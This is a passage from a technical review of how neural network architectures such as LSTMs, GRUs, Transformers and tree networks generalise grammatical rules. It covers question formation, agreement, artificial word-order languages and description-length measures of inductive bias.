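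Benchmarks also overlap, so matching results across them can be weaker evidence than they seem. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* takes its suites for agreement, reflexives and NPIs from Marvin and Linzen's test set, which several studies in the previous section also used. Models may even learn different phenomena from the same training sentences. When Dai and colleagues removed the indirect evidence for one phenomenon, accuracy on other phenomena in the same BLiMP category fell by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 points for phenomena in other categories. An architecture that learns poorly from one kind of sentence could therefore do worse on several related tests.

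The reply holds for networks that build phrases from parsed trees. RNNGs beat LSTMs on agreement in Wikipedia sentences, on Marvin and Linzen's pairs and on the 34 suites, in experiments by two research groups using different text. Kuncoro and colleagues' controls had already suggested that the advantage comes from the step that combines a finished phrase into a single vector. The other suites mainly add confidence that the effect is not specific to one set of sentences.

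Designers could also use a profile to test a bias by predicting where it should help. For example, the ON-LSTM's ordered memory should protect information about the subject while the network reads other words. Five of the 34 suites test this directly with a second version that adds words before the point of measurement. The ON-LSTM's scores were less stable across the two versions than the RNNG's, but this again compares a network trained on trees with one that was not. A comparison with a plain LSTM of the same size would be more informative, but the LSTM in that study had less than a quarter as many units per layer as the ON-LSTM.

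## Training data that fit two rules

Patil's filters removed some of the evidence for the right rule from Wikipedia. An experimenter who writes the training data can go further and make every example fit both a hierarchical rule and a linear rule, then test the network on sentences where the rules give different answers.

### Moving an auxiliary

The best-known test case is the English yes/no question. To turn "The zebra does chuckle" into a question, a speaker moves "does" to the front. "Does" is both the main verb's auxiliary and the first auxiliary in the sentence, so a learner could adopt the hierarchical rule "move the main verb's auxiliary" or the linear rule "move the first auxiliary". The rules produce different questions when the subject has a relative clause with its own auxiliary. The hierarchical rule turns "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" into "Do your zebras that don't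 dance chuckle?", while the linear rule turns it into "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

Chomsky claimed that children almost never hear questions of this kind, though some linguists dispute this. An experimenter can leave such questions out of a network's training data.

In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (2018), McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained networks on data that fit two rules, using a small artificial fragment of English. The networks had to either copy a sentence or turn it into a question, depending on its last symbol. McCoy, Frank and Linzen extended this work in a 2020 paper.

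| Sentence | Copy it | Make it a question |
|---|---|---|
| the newts do see my yak | in training | in training |
| the newts do see my yak who does fly | in training | in training |
| the newts who don't fly do see my yak | in training | only in the generalisation set |

The copying task gives the network examples of subjects with relative clauses. Without them, the training data would be consistent with a grammar that doesn't allow such subjects, and the network's answers in the last cell would be little evidence of which rule it had learned.

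The networks rarely produced a whole question correctly in the generalisation set, because they cut sentences short or confused similar words. McCoy and co-authors therefore scored only the first word, which is "do" under the hierarchical rule and "don't" under the linear one. They left out sentences whose two auxiliaries were the same, and those with one singular and one plural auxiliary, since a network could then pick the form that agrees with the subject. In the 2020 experiments, most networks began with one of the two auxiliaries over 98% of the time, so a score of 5% means a network followed the linear rule in nearly all the other cases.

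Each model had a recurrent encoder that read the sentence and a recurrent decoder that started from the encoder's final state and wrote the output word by word. Some models had attention, which gives the decoder a weighted sum of all the encoder's states at each step. The weights in location-based attention depend only on what the decoder has done so far, while those in content-based attention also depend on the encoder's states.

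### An apparent success

The 2018 study covered SRNs, GRUs and LSTMs, each with and without attention. It trained these six designs on two versions of the language, with 100 seeds for each combination, or 1,200 networks in all. One version used the auxiliaries "can", "could", "will" and "would", which never change form, and the other used "do", "does" and their negatives, which agree with the subject. Agreement is an indirect clue to phrase structure. In "the walruses that the newt does confuse do high-five your peacocks", for example, "do" agrees with "walruses" rather than the nearer "newt". All six designs chose the main auxiliary more often when the language had agreement.

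Only the GRU with attention strongly preferred the main auxiliary. The GRU without attention chose the first auxiliary nearly every time, and so did most LSTMs, although one LSTM with attention was almost perfect. The SRNs had no clear preference and often began with an auxiliary that wasn't in the sentence.

The GRU did better on the first word of its questions than on the questions as a whole. In 24% of its outputs, it put the main auxiliary at the front but deleted the other one, turning "his newt who can giggle could swim" into "could his newt who giggle could swim". Children never made this error in the experiment that McCoy and colleagues used for comparison. In another 21%, it put the main auxiliary at the front and deleted nothing, which is a common error in children. It put the main auxiliary at the front and deleted it from its original position in only 3% of its outputs. First-word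 accuracy therefore measures one part of the hierarchical rule, the choice of which auxiliary to move.

The researchers also trained linear classifiers to identify the main auxiliary from the encoder's final state. These worked well for every LSTM and GRU design, including the GRU that always moved the first auxiliary. Those networks had the information that the hierarchical rule needs but learned a different rule.

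### Nine designs and a second task

For the 2020 experiments, McCoy and colleagues tested both types of attention, for a total of nine designs, and added the tense task. In training, networks copied past-tense sentences of every kind but changed sentences into the present only where agreement with the subject and agreement with the most recent noun give the same verb forms. The past tense doesn't show number, so the copied sentences fit both rules. Including the control experiments, they trained over 3,500 models, with 100 seeds per design. The table gives the median percentage of answers that followed the hierarchical rule.

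| Recurrent unit | Attention | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | none | – | – |
| SRN | location-based | 43 | 0 |
| SRN | content-based | 64 | 0 |
| GRU | none | 1 | 4 |
| GRU | location-based | 78 | 0 |
| GRU | content-based | 17 | 0 |
| LSTM | none | 2 | 4 |
| LSTM | location-based | 5 | 0 |
| LSTM | content-based | 1 | 0 |

The SRN without attention confused words of the same part of speech and failed even on ordinary test sentences, so its preference is unknown.

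The question column shows no simple effect of gates or attention. Location-based attention raised the GRU from 1% to 78% but the LSTM only from 2% to 5%. The SRN did better with content-based attention than with location-based attention, while the GRU did better with location-based attention. With location-based attention, the SRN showed little preference between the first auxiliary, which it chose 45% of the time, and the main one, which it chose 43% of the time.

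Individual results also varied widely around the medians. First-word accuracy for SRNs with content-based attention ranged from 17% to 90% across seeds, so someone who trained a single copy could have reported a strong bias toward either rule. The learning rate and the number of units also seemed to affect which rule a network favored, but McCoy and colleagues could not interpret the pattern.

The tense column shows why the second task was necessary. A network might choose the main auxiliary for a reason specific to questions, such as a tendency to produce word sequences that were common in training. If the GRU with location-based attention had a general preference for phrase structure, it should also have made verbs agree with their subjects, but it never did. McCoy and colleagues conclude that whatever bias it has is not hierarchical, and that the nature of that bias remains unclear.

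Failing one task is good evidence against a general hierarchical bias, but passing both would be weaker evidence for one. The tasks share a small grammar in which no relative clause contains another. The subject noun is also always the second word of the sentence, so a network that made the main verb agree with the first noun would get a perfect score on the tense task. Kuncoro and colleagues found the same confound in Wikipedia sentences.

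### Bounding the LSTM's cell

The LSTM and the GRU with location-based attention differed by 73 points on questions. To test whether counting was responsible, McCoy and colleagues built an LSTM that can't count, by scaling its two gates so that their weights add up to 1:

c(t) = f(t) / (f(t) + i(t)) ∘ c(t−1) + i(t) / (f(t) + i(t)) ∘ k(t)

Suppose both gates are 1 and the candidate is +1 at every word. Over the first three words, the value in an ordinary cell is 1, 2, 3, while the value in the modified cell is 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and never reaches 1. The reverse change to the GRU gave it a separate input gate so that its state could grow without limit. Both kinds of network had location-based attention.

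| Network | State bounded | State unbounded |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 43% | 5% |
| GRU | 78% | 54% |

Both changes went in the predicted direction, and the effect on the LSTM was large. But a bounded state is not enough for the hierarchical rule, since the GRU without attention also has one and chose the main auxiliary only 1% of the time. Removing the bound also did more than let the GRU count. It added a third gate with its own weights, and the share of ordinary test sentences the network got exactly right rose from 77% to 99%. The experiment covered only questions.

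### Networks that follow a tree

The ON-LSTM, whose ordered units should favour nested structure, did no better than an ordinary LSTM. It chose the main auxiliary in 5% of questions and made the verb agree with the subject in 5% of tense sentences.

McCoy and colleagues then tried networks that compute along a parse tree. The encoder combines neighbouring words or phrases into a vector for the larger phrase, until one vector represents the sentence. The decoder reverses this, splitting each vector in two until it reaches single words. A tree in the encoder alone raised the score on questions only to 13%. A tree in the decoder alone raised it to 90%, but that network got almost no ordinary test sentences exactly right. With trees in both, the network learned the task and chose the main auxiliary in 99% of questions. It got 69% of the generalisation questions entirely right, while all the other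 networks were close to zero.

A tree network differs from a sequential one in that it computes along a tree and receives information about the sentence's structure. Two control experiments separated these differences. One gave a sequential GRU the correct structure as brackets in its input and output. The other gave the tree network wrong trees, in which each word joins everything after it.

| Network (no attention) | Questions | Tense |
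|---|---|---|
| GRU, words only | 1% | 4% |
| GRU, words and brackets | 35% | 0% |
| Tree network, wrong trees | 5% | 7% |
| Tree network, correct trees | 99% | 94% |

The network needed both tree-shaped computation and the right trees to favor the hierarchical rule when the training data fit both rules. When the data clearly supported the linear rule, the tree network learned it instead, following it in 100% of questions and 99% of tense sentences. The sequential GRU also learned whichever rule the data supported.

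DuSell and Cotterell (2025) note in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* that the tree network's computation followed the correct tree for the output as well as the input. The tree for a correct question has a place for an auxiliary inside the relative clause and none before the main verb, which may reveal part of the answer. On the tense task, "swims" and "swim" fit the same tree, so the network's 94% is better evidence of a preference.

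McCoy and colleagues also tried to give a sequential network indirect evidence. They trained GRUs on both tasks at once, using data that fit only the hierarchical rule for one task and data that fit both rules for the other. The score on the ambiguous task rose only from 1% to 9% for questions and from 4% to 17% for tense. When they added auxiliaries to the tense sentences, so that both tasks used forms like "do read", the tense score rose to 99% but the question score stayed at 1%.

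They suspect the jump has nothing to do with a general lesson about hierarchy. The question data included sentences to copy, such as "my zebras by the yak do read", which directly show that the verb agrees with the subject. Examples that seem irrelevant to a rule can therefore contain evidence for it.

### Transformers and two more tasks

*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (Petty and Frank, 2021) compares small Transformers with LSTMs and GRUs on four tasks, using ten random seeds per design. The recurrent networks had one layer, and each type was tested without attention and with each of two forms of content-based attention.

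On questions, the median Transformer chose the main auxiliary 0.03% of the time, while the best recurrent design, a GRU with attention, chose it 32.9% of the time. On tense, every design followed the linear rule.

One of the new tasks was negation. In "The bird will sing because the cat will swim", the first auxiliary is also the main one, so both rules put "not" in the same place. The test sentences began with the "because" clause, and every design put "not" in the wrong clause almost every time. The other new task was to translate sentences into a simple logical notation, which required identifying whom "himself" refers to. In "The boy by the king sees himself", the hierarchical answer is the boy and the linear answer is the king. Transformers and GRUs overwhelmingly gave the linear answer, but the median LSTM without attention gave the hierarchical one in 65.8% of cases.

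On questions, a GRU with attention looked the most hierarchical of the recurrent designs, and an LSTM without attention was among the most linear. On the other task, the LSTM without attention looked the most hierarchical. This difference supports McCoy and colleagues' decision not to infer a general bias from one task.

### Speech to children

Artificial sentences from a 75-word vocabulary contain few of the clues that a child might use. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained LSTMs and Transformers on about 8.5 million words of adults' speech to children, which is near the low end of what an American child hears by the age of three. They trained ten copies of each design to predict the next word, and the two designs did about equally well, with perplexities of 20.05 for the LSTM and 19.69 for the Transformer.

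Yedetore and colleagues didn't remove disambiguating questions from this text. Their experiment therefore tests whether what children hear is enough for a network without a hierarchical bias to learn the hierarchical rule. It tests the network's preference between the two rules less directly than an experiment with fully ambiguous data would.

For each test sentence, the networks had to choose among six questions. For "The dog who has seen a boy did try", the questions began with "has" or "did" and omitted the first auxiliary, the main one or neither. The hierarchical answer, "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?", was the second-rarest choice for both LSTMs and Transformers. The most common was "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", perhaps because every short sequence of words in it is ordinary English. Even if the question that begins with "did" and omits nothing also counts as hierarchical,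 LSTMs gave hierarchical answers 26% of the time and Transformers 27%, below the 33% expected from random choice.

In a second experiment, the networks learned to turn statements into questions from 10,870 pairs taken from the same kind of speech. On similar sentences, they nearly always chose the right first word for the question. On sentences where the two rules give different questions, both LSTMs and Transformers followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. Training the networks to predict words first helped LSTMs slightly and made Transformers worse.

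The choice also depended on which auxiliaries the sentence contained. For some pairs, the Transformers usually began the question with the same auxiliary, wherever it appeared in the sentence. This behaviour follows neither of the two rules, but a test with two possible answers would have classified it as one or the other.

The similar results suggest that the data mattered more than the difference between recurrence and attention.

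### Learning from text before the ambiguous task

Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about the same kind of speech, but only for Transformers. They first trained a Transformer to fill in missing stretches of ordinary text, then trained it on 100,000 ambiguous artificial examples and tested which auxiliary it moved. Its preference may come from the first stage, so the experiment shows which biases a network can acquire from text, and architecture is only one influence on those biases.

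After training on five million words of child-directed speech, the best model chose the main auxiliary in 73% of questions. The same model reached 46% after ten million words of Wikipedia. In a larger comparison, the model needed about a billion words of Wikipedia to pass 50%, but only about 100 million words of general web text or simplified Wikipedia. Adding the child-directed speech to 100 million words of web text didn't help.

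Mueller and Linzen chose how long to train on the speech based on results on the tasks they were testing, then used the same number of steps for Wikipedia, which may have favoured the speech. It is also hard to say why their results differ from those of Yedetore and colleagues, since the two studies used different training objectives, kinds of question data and tests.

The number of layers mattered more than their width. With everything else fixed, a model with two layers in each half chose the main auxiliary in 49% of questions, and one with eight layers in each half did so in 73%. Sixteen layers did no better than eight. At eight layers, the widest model did worse than one of medium width.

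Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, measured the effect of evidence in earlier text on later learning. They trained Transformers on two texts in turn, each of 50 million tokens. They filtered the second text, which was in English, to remove sentences that could distinguish agreement with the subject from agreement with the nearest noun. The first text either lacked such sentences too or contained many of them.

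When both texts were in English, the evidence in the first text raised accuracy on agreement pairs from 56.0% to 61.5%. When the first text was in German, Russian or Japanese, the evidence raised accuracy by between 0.5 and 1.7 percentage points. The evidence has a small but lasting effect, and a Transformer trained on ambiguous natural text does little better than chance.

### Training for longer

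Researchers usually stop training a network when it no longer improves on held-out examples of the kind it has trained on. In McCoy and colleagues' experiments, that could happen after only one and a half passes through the training data. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained their Transformers for 300,000 steps, continuing long after the models had mastered the ordinary examples.

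When earlier studies would have stopped training, average accuracy on the generalisation set was below 40% for questions and below 50% for tense. By the end of training it had risen to about 80%, and several seeds were nearly perfect. The models were sequential Transformers without any tree structure, ranging from two to ten layers. Those of medium depth switched to the hierarchical rule most often, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely did.

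A preference measured at one point in training may thus be a stage that the network passes through. Michaelov and Arnett's results raise the same problem for agreement scores. The results of Murty and colleagues also weaken Petty and Frank's conclusion, since Petty and Frank stopped training early. But Murty and colleagues also trained their Transformers differently, using a single network that predicted every word of the input and the output.

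### What the training rewards

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, separated the effect of this objective from the effect of long training. They trained Transformers on five tasks, including questions and tense, and compared five objectives with five seeds each.

The important difference between language modelling and sequence-to-sequence training is which words the network is trained to predict. When the statement "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait" is followed by its question, a sequence-to-sequence network is trained to predict only the words of the question, while a language model is also trained to predict the words of the statement. Language modelling was the only objective that reliably gave strong hierarchical generalisation on all five tasks. Its average accuracy was about 75% on questions and tense, and some seeds reached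 100%.

The other objectives mostly did much worse, although the networks trained for just as long. One of them used the same kind of network as the language model but trained it to predict only the output. Its average on questions never rose above 60%, whatever the number of layers, units or attention heads. Predicting the input as well therefore seems to matter, and not only the switch from two networks to one.

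Ahuja and colleagues also tested a recurrent network, a two-layer GRU. It generalised hierarchically on questions when they trained it as a language model, but not when they used the sequence-to-sequence objective. At least some of what McCoy and colleagues observed in 2020 was therefore due to the combination of a recurrent network and that objective.

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that phrase structure is the simpler explanation for whole sentences, even if "move the first auxiliary" is simpler for one word. To test this, they wrote several grammars for a task in which the network predicts the verb after phrases like "my zebra by the yaks". They scored each grammar by adding two log probabilities, one measuring its simplicity and the other its fit to the training sentences. Higher (less negative) scores are better.

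| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 sentence types | Fit, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical rule | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Linear rule | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| Any word category may follow any other | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

With 120 types of sentence, the hierarchical grammar beats the linear one because it can reuse its description of a noun phrase, so it needs 38 rules rather than 63. With only 12 types, a grammar with almost no structure beats both. Transformers trained on the 120 types made nearly every verb agree with its subject, while those trained on 12 types favored neither rule. This match between the grammars and the transformers is suggestive, but it rests on two datasets and on grammars that the researchers mostly wrote by hand.

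Both rules can also exist in one network. Ahuja and colleagues studied a Transformer that, partway through training, chose the main auxiliary in 30% of questions. By switching off the other attention heads, they found one set of heads that chose the main auxiliary every time and another that always chose the first auxiliary. Both sets remained late in training, when the whole network mostly followed the hierarchical rule. After the researchers added 10,000 examples that showed the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a set that followed the linear one.

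The GRU experiment covered only questions, and no sequential recurrent network in McCoy and colleagues' experiments passed the tense task. DuSell and Cotterell trained SRNs and LSTMs as language models on both tasks, with about 200,000 parameters each. Neither design got the whole output right on 90% of ordinary test sentences, so their answers on the generalisation set are weak evidence of which rule they favour. DuSell and Cotterell attribute the low accuracy to the fixed-size state, from which the network has to reproduce a whole sentence.

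Their most successful design was a Transformer with a stack that can track several possible parses at once. On average, it gave 32% of its probability to the completely correct question, while earlier sequential networks had given it close to zero. On the tense task, it still preferred the most recent noun. The evidence that recurrent networks have a linear preference on that task comes from sequence-to-sequence models whose training stopped early.

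## Artificial languages and direct measures of bias

McCoy and colleagues controlled which sentences their networks saw in training. Other researchers change one property of the language itself, such as word order, and keep everything else the same, so a change in what the network learns must come from how it handles that property. Researchers can also measure bias without a grammar test, by measuring how easily a network learns each of several continuations of the same data.

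### English in other word orders

In *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen rewrote a parsed collection of English newspaper text in all six orders of subject (S), verb (V) and object (O). In the SOV version, "The man eats the apples" became "The man the apples eats". For a seventh version, they picked one of the six orders at random for each sentence. All seven versions had the same content, so topic and vocabulary can't explain differences in the results.

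They removed one verb from each sentence and trained an LSTM to predict whether the verb's subject and object were singular or plural. The LSTM was bidirectional, with 150 units. It read towards the gap from both ends of the sentence, so the most recent noun on either side is the one closest to the verb. The table averages four runs. Its second column gives the share of sentences in which another argument of a verb acts as an attractor for the subject.

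| Order | Sentences with such an attractor (%) | Subject accuracy (%) | Object accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVO | 13.2 | 95.4 | 87.3 |
| VSO | 6.7 | 95.1 | 82.8 |
| OVS | 8.1 | 95.7 | 83.7 |
| OSV | 14.8 | 93.6 | 78.9 |
| SOV | 78.1 | 90.6 | 79.2 |
| VOS | 69.5 | 89.5 | 84.0 |
| Random | 32.2 | 88.6 | 74.1 |

Among the fixed orders, the LSTM was worst at subjects in SOV and VOS, where the object comes between the subject and the verb. The low scores for random order are weak evidence about bias, because any learner would struggle without a fixed order, when "the lawyer saw the doctor" doesn't show who saw whom.

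The SOV and VOS texts still contain many sentences showing that the noun nearest the verb need not be the subject. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained new LSTMs on only the sentences without a direct object. These sentences are equally consistent with the rule that the subject is the argument nearest the verb and the rule that it is the argument farthest from the verb. The table gives subject accuracy in percent on sentence types that distinguish the two rules and on some that don't.

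| Test sentences | SOV | VOS |
|---|---|---|
| Object differs from the subject in number | 60.3 | 48.3 |
| Object has the same number as the subject | 92.8 | 94.0 |
| No object, but another noun is an attractor | 79.2 | 83.1 |

Ravfogel and colleagues call this strong evidence of a recency bias, but the bias is only partial. A network that always used the noun nearest the verb would score close to zero in the first row, whereas these networks got about half of those sentences right. They seem to have given the two nouns similar weight.

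Case marking almost removed the effect of word order. The researchers added endings that marked each noun's number and whether it was a subject or object, such as "-kar" for a singular subject and "-ker" for a plural object. Subject accuracy then reached about 99% in VOS, OVS and random order, and object accuracy in random order rose from 74.1% to 98.7%. Endings that marked only number still raised object accuracy in random order to 86.1%.

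### Sixty-four word orders

White and Cotterell (2021), in *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages*, object that this method changes the order of subject, verb and object but keeps English word order within phrases. Across the world's languages, word order in one kind of phrase tends to correlate with word order in others, so English noun phrases may fit an SVO sentence better than an SOV one.

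They wrote a small grammar from scratch, with invented words such as "povify" and "fusbenders", and gave it six switches.

| Switch | Set to 0 | Set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | subject, then verb phrase | verb phrase, then subject |
| Verb phrase | object, then verb | verb, then object |
| Complement clause | word like "that" at the end | word like "that" at the start |
| Prepositional phrase | before the noun | after the noun |
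| Adjective | before the noun | after the noun |
| Relative clause | before the noun | after the noun |

Six binary switches set the word order, which gives 2⁶ = 64 grammars. English is roughly 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, and Japanese is all zeros. White and Cotterell generated 100,000 sentences and reordered them to fit each grammar. They split each reordered version into ten parts and trained one LSTM and one Transformer on 8,000 sentences from each part, for a total of 1,280 models.

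If reordering never makes two sentences identical, it leaves the probability of each sentence unchanged, so a perfect predictor would have the same perplexity in all 64 languages. Any differences in perplexity must therefore come from the learner.

The LSTMs had nearly the same perplexity in every language. The Transformers' perplexity varied considerably, but not in line with how common each order is among human languages. They did about as well with OVS, which is very rare, as with SOV, which is the most common.

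White and Cotterell's conclusion that LSTMs have little preference for any word order contradicts Ravfogel and colleagues, but the two results may be compatible. Perplexity averages over all words, and agreement affects only a few of them. The artificial grammars also put a particle after each noun to mark it as subject or object. Such marking nearly eliminated the effect of word order in the altered English, so it could also have hidden a recency bias in the artificial grammars. Testing LSTMs on agreement in the 64 grammars, without the particles, would show whether it hid one.

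Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, found the same contrast between the two designs. They trained small GPT-2 models and LSTMs on English, on English with every sentence reversed, and on English with a negation whose position depended on whether the sentence had an odd or even number of words. GPT-2's final prediction error was up to 2.25 times as high on reversed English as on ordinary English, while the LSTM's differed little. Wang and Ma ran each condition only once, so this is weak evidence.

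### The continuation that costs the fewest bits

In *What they do when in doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) trained networks on puzzles with more than one possible answer. For example, a function that turns 3 into 6 could turn 4 into 6 if it always gives 6, 7 if it adds three, or 8 if it doubles. The numbers were written as strings, so that "aaa" becomes "bbbbbb".

The simplest test is to give the trained network "aaaa" and count the b's in its answer. This reveals little if the answer fits none of the rules. Kharitonov and Chaabouni therefore also measure how cheaply the network can encode the answers that each rule would give. An answer to which the network assigns probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and 1/8 costs three. After each answer, they retrain the network from the same starting weights with that answer added to its training data, then move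 on to the next input:

description length = sum over new inputs of −log₂ p(the rule's answer, after training on all earlier examples)

The network is biased towards the rule with the shortest description length. The table works through two new inputs with invented probabilities.

| Rule | Answer to "aaaa" | Probability | Bits | Answer to "aa" | Probability | Bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
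| Always 6 | 6 b's | 1/4 | 2 | 6 b's | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Add three | 7 b's | 1/8 | 3 | 5 b's | 1/4 | 2 | 5 |
| Double | 8 b's | 1/2 | 1 | 4 b's | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |

This network is biased toward doubling. The probabilities for "aa" add up to more than 1 because they come from three separately trained networks, one for each rule. Because the network is retrained after each answer, a rule also scores well if the network learns it after an example or two.

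Kharitonov and Chaabouni used encoder-decoder networks and trained 100 copies of each design on a single example. These are the average description lengths for LSTMs without attention, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

| Training example | Same output every time | Add | Double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 a's become 10 b's | 18.60 | 17.12 | 50.83 |
| 10 a's become 20 b's | 25.15 | 0.68 | 26.58 |
| 15 a's become 30 b's | 43.65 | 19.24 | 4.67 |
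| 20 a's become 40 b's | 57.32 | 25.42 | 0.31 |

After the example with 10 a's, 95% of the LSTMs added ten on every test input, and after the one with 20 a's, 94% doubled. Transformers and convolutional networks gave the same output every time. In a related task, every LSTM without attention that saw a single example, in which 40 a's became 40 b's, then matched the number of b's to the number of a's on new inputs. When the example had only 10 a's, giving the same output every time had a shorter description length than matching the number of a's.

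Another task compared a hierarchical rule with a linear one. The training data were four strings of nine symbols, such as "aaaabaaaa", for which the correct output is "b". The hierarchical rule is to output the middle symbol, and the linear rule is to output the fifth. On strings of other lengths, LSTMs without attention had a description length of 31.04 nats for the hierarchical rule and 61.84 for the linear one. Only 5% of the copies followed the hierarchical rule perfectly and none followed the linear one, so counting perfect copies would have shown much less about the networks' bias.

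This result seems to conflict with the linear preferences that McCoy and colleagues found in LSTMs. Kharitonov and Chaabouni attribute the difference to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They used a dropout rate of 0.5, while McCoy and colleagues used 0.1. Without dropout, Kharitonov and Chaabouni's LSTMs showed no clear preference.

The hierarchical label is also doubtful. Every string in the task repeats one symbol, except possibly in the middle. The rule "output the symbol that differs from the first one, if there is one" therefore always gives the same answer as the hierarchical rule, without locating the middle. Description length shows which set of answers a network learns more easily, but the experimenter still has to check which rules produce those answers.

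When the researchers varied the number of layers, units and input dimensions, the preferred rule changed in only three of 136 settings. In one of these, using 128 units instead of 512 made LSTMs without attention prefer adding to doubling.

### A solution that training does not favour

An LSTM trained on strings of the form aⁿbⁿ fails once n is large enough, even though an LSTM can in principle count much further. To find out why, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) set the weights of a three-unit LSTM by hand in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*. One cell unit counts, and weights of 127 push the gates so close to 0 or 1 that the count stays accurate. The network was right on every string up to n = 1,500, and the construction works for any n.

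They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the seed, dropout and other settings. The best one had seen no n above 21 in training. It was correct up to n = 72, then began to accept strings with one "b" too few. Over the whole test set, it correctly predicted 77.3% of the symbols that are fully determined by the preceding ones.

More training or a better search might not help, because the hand-built network scores worse or no better on the usual objectives. These objectives are the prediction error plus a penalty for large weights. The L1 penalty sums the absolute values of the weights, and the L2 penalty sums their squares. The table gives the lowest objective value that Lan and colleagues found near each network, where lower is better.

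| Objective | Hand-built network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With L1 penalty (scaled by 0.1) | 250 | 16.7 |
| With L2 penalty (scaled by 0.1) | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

A network trained without a penalty or early stopping reached a slightly lower prediction error than the hand-built network (0.357), but its accuracy was only 65%. It had fitted chance features of its training sample.

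The description-length objective, in the last row, adds the number of bits needed to write down the weights to the prediction error. Each weight is written as a fraction, and more digits take more bits. The weight 127 takes 19 bits, while 0.637, or 637/1000, takes 43. The L2 penalty is instead larger for 127, at 16,129, than for 0.637, at about 0.4. In the region that Lan and colleagues explored, only the description-length objective had its minimum at the hand-built network.

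That region was only a grid along two random directions around each network, so better or worse solutions may exist elsewhere. Description length also changes in jumps, which rules out ordinary gradient-based training. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) had used an evolutionary search instead in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*. It found small networks for aⁿbⁿ and similar languages, which they proved correct for strings of any length. According to *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025), the search failed on nested brackets of two types.

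When a recurrent network fails to learn a rule, suitable weights may not exist, the objective may favour other weights, or training may not find the weights the objective favours. Only the absence of suitable weights is a limit on what the architecture can compute. The hand-built LSTM shows that suitable weights exist for aⁿbⁿ, and Ahuja and colleagues' GRU results on questions show that the objective matters for grammar too. But an LSTM's failure at n = 73 is weak evidence about agreement in sentences of ordinary length.

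### Recognising formal languages

In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) tried to separate what an architecture can learn from what it tends to learn. They trained SRNs, LSTMs and Transformers to judge whether strings belong to each of 18 formal languages. All the networks had five layers and about 64,000 parameters. They were trained on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500.

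To measure bias, the researchers used strings of at most 40 symbols to decide when to stop training, so the network got no information about how to treat longer ones. They report the average of ten runs. To measure what each design can learn, they used strings of up to 80 symbols to decide when to stop, and they report the best of 40 runs. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the languages.

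| Language | SRN, average | LSTM, average | Transformer, average | SRN, best | LSTM, best | Transformer, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd number of 1s | 71 | 90 | 56 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Two bracket types, nested up to three deep | 95 | 91 | 70 | 100 | 98 | 82 |
| First and last symbols match | 60 | 83 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| More 1s than 0s | 90 | 95 | 97 | 95 | 100 | 100 |

Gates gave no advantage on nested brackets, the closest match to nested subjects and verbs, where the SRN did at least as well as the LSTM. The LSTM was clearly better at matching the first and last symbols, which requires remembering one item over a long distance. The SRN's best run also solved that task, so its average of 60% reflects the difficulty of training it. The recurrent networks beat the Transformer on 15 of the 18 languages in the bias experiments.

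The averages slightly overstate performance, because Butoi and colleagues report results for whichever of four training objectives did best on the test set. The way they posed the task also affected the results. An earlier study trained networks to output an answer instead of judging strings, and it found the opposite ranking on the language in the third row. Recurrent networks excelled there, while Transformers struggled.

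### How much data state tracking needs

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, compared how many training examples a six-layer Transformer and several one-layer recurrent networks need, including an LSTM with 768 units. In their main task, the network adds up numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. When the divisor is 2, it has to track whether it has read an odd or even number of 1s. The table gives the smallest number of examples from which each design learned this odd-or-even task on strings of 2 to 20 symbols.

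| What the network learns to output | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final answer | not learned | 64 |
| Every running answer, after the whole input | 744 | 13,400 |
| The running answer at each symbol | about 2,000 | 2 |

The LSTM needs far less data than the Transformer for the first and third formats. The Transformer does much better on the second because it can look back at the input, while the LSTM has to reconstruct its intermediate answers from a single fixed-size state. Any claim that LSTMs are biased towards state tracking therefore has to specify the output format. The figures are also optimistic, since the researchers counted a sample size as sufficient if just one of 15 runs succeeded.

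They explain the LSTM's advantage by the fact that it applies the same update at every step, so training on short strings helps with long ones. To test this, they trained a separate network for each length, added up the examples these networks needed, and divided the total by the number a single network needed for all lengths. A ratio well above 1 means that the network shares what it learns across lengths. LSTMs had ratios well above 1 in the first and third formats. Transformers never had a ratio much above 1, and theirs was 0.28 in the second format, where one Transformer for all lengths needed over three times as many examples as the separate ones combined.

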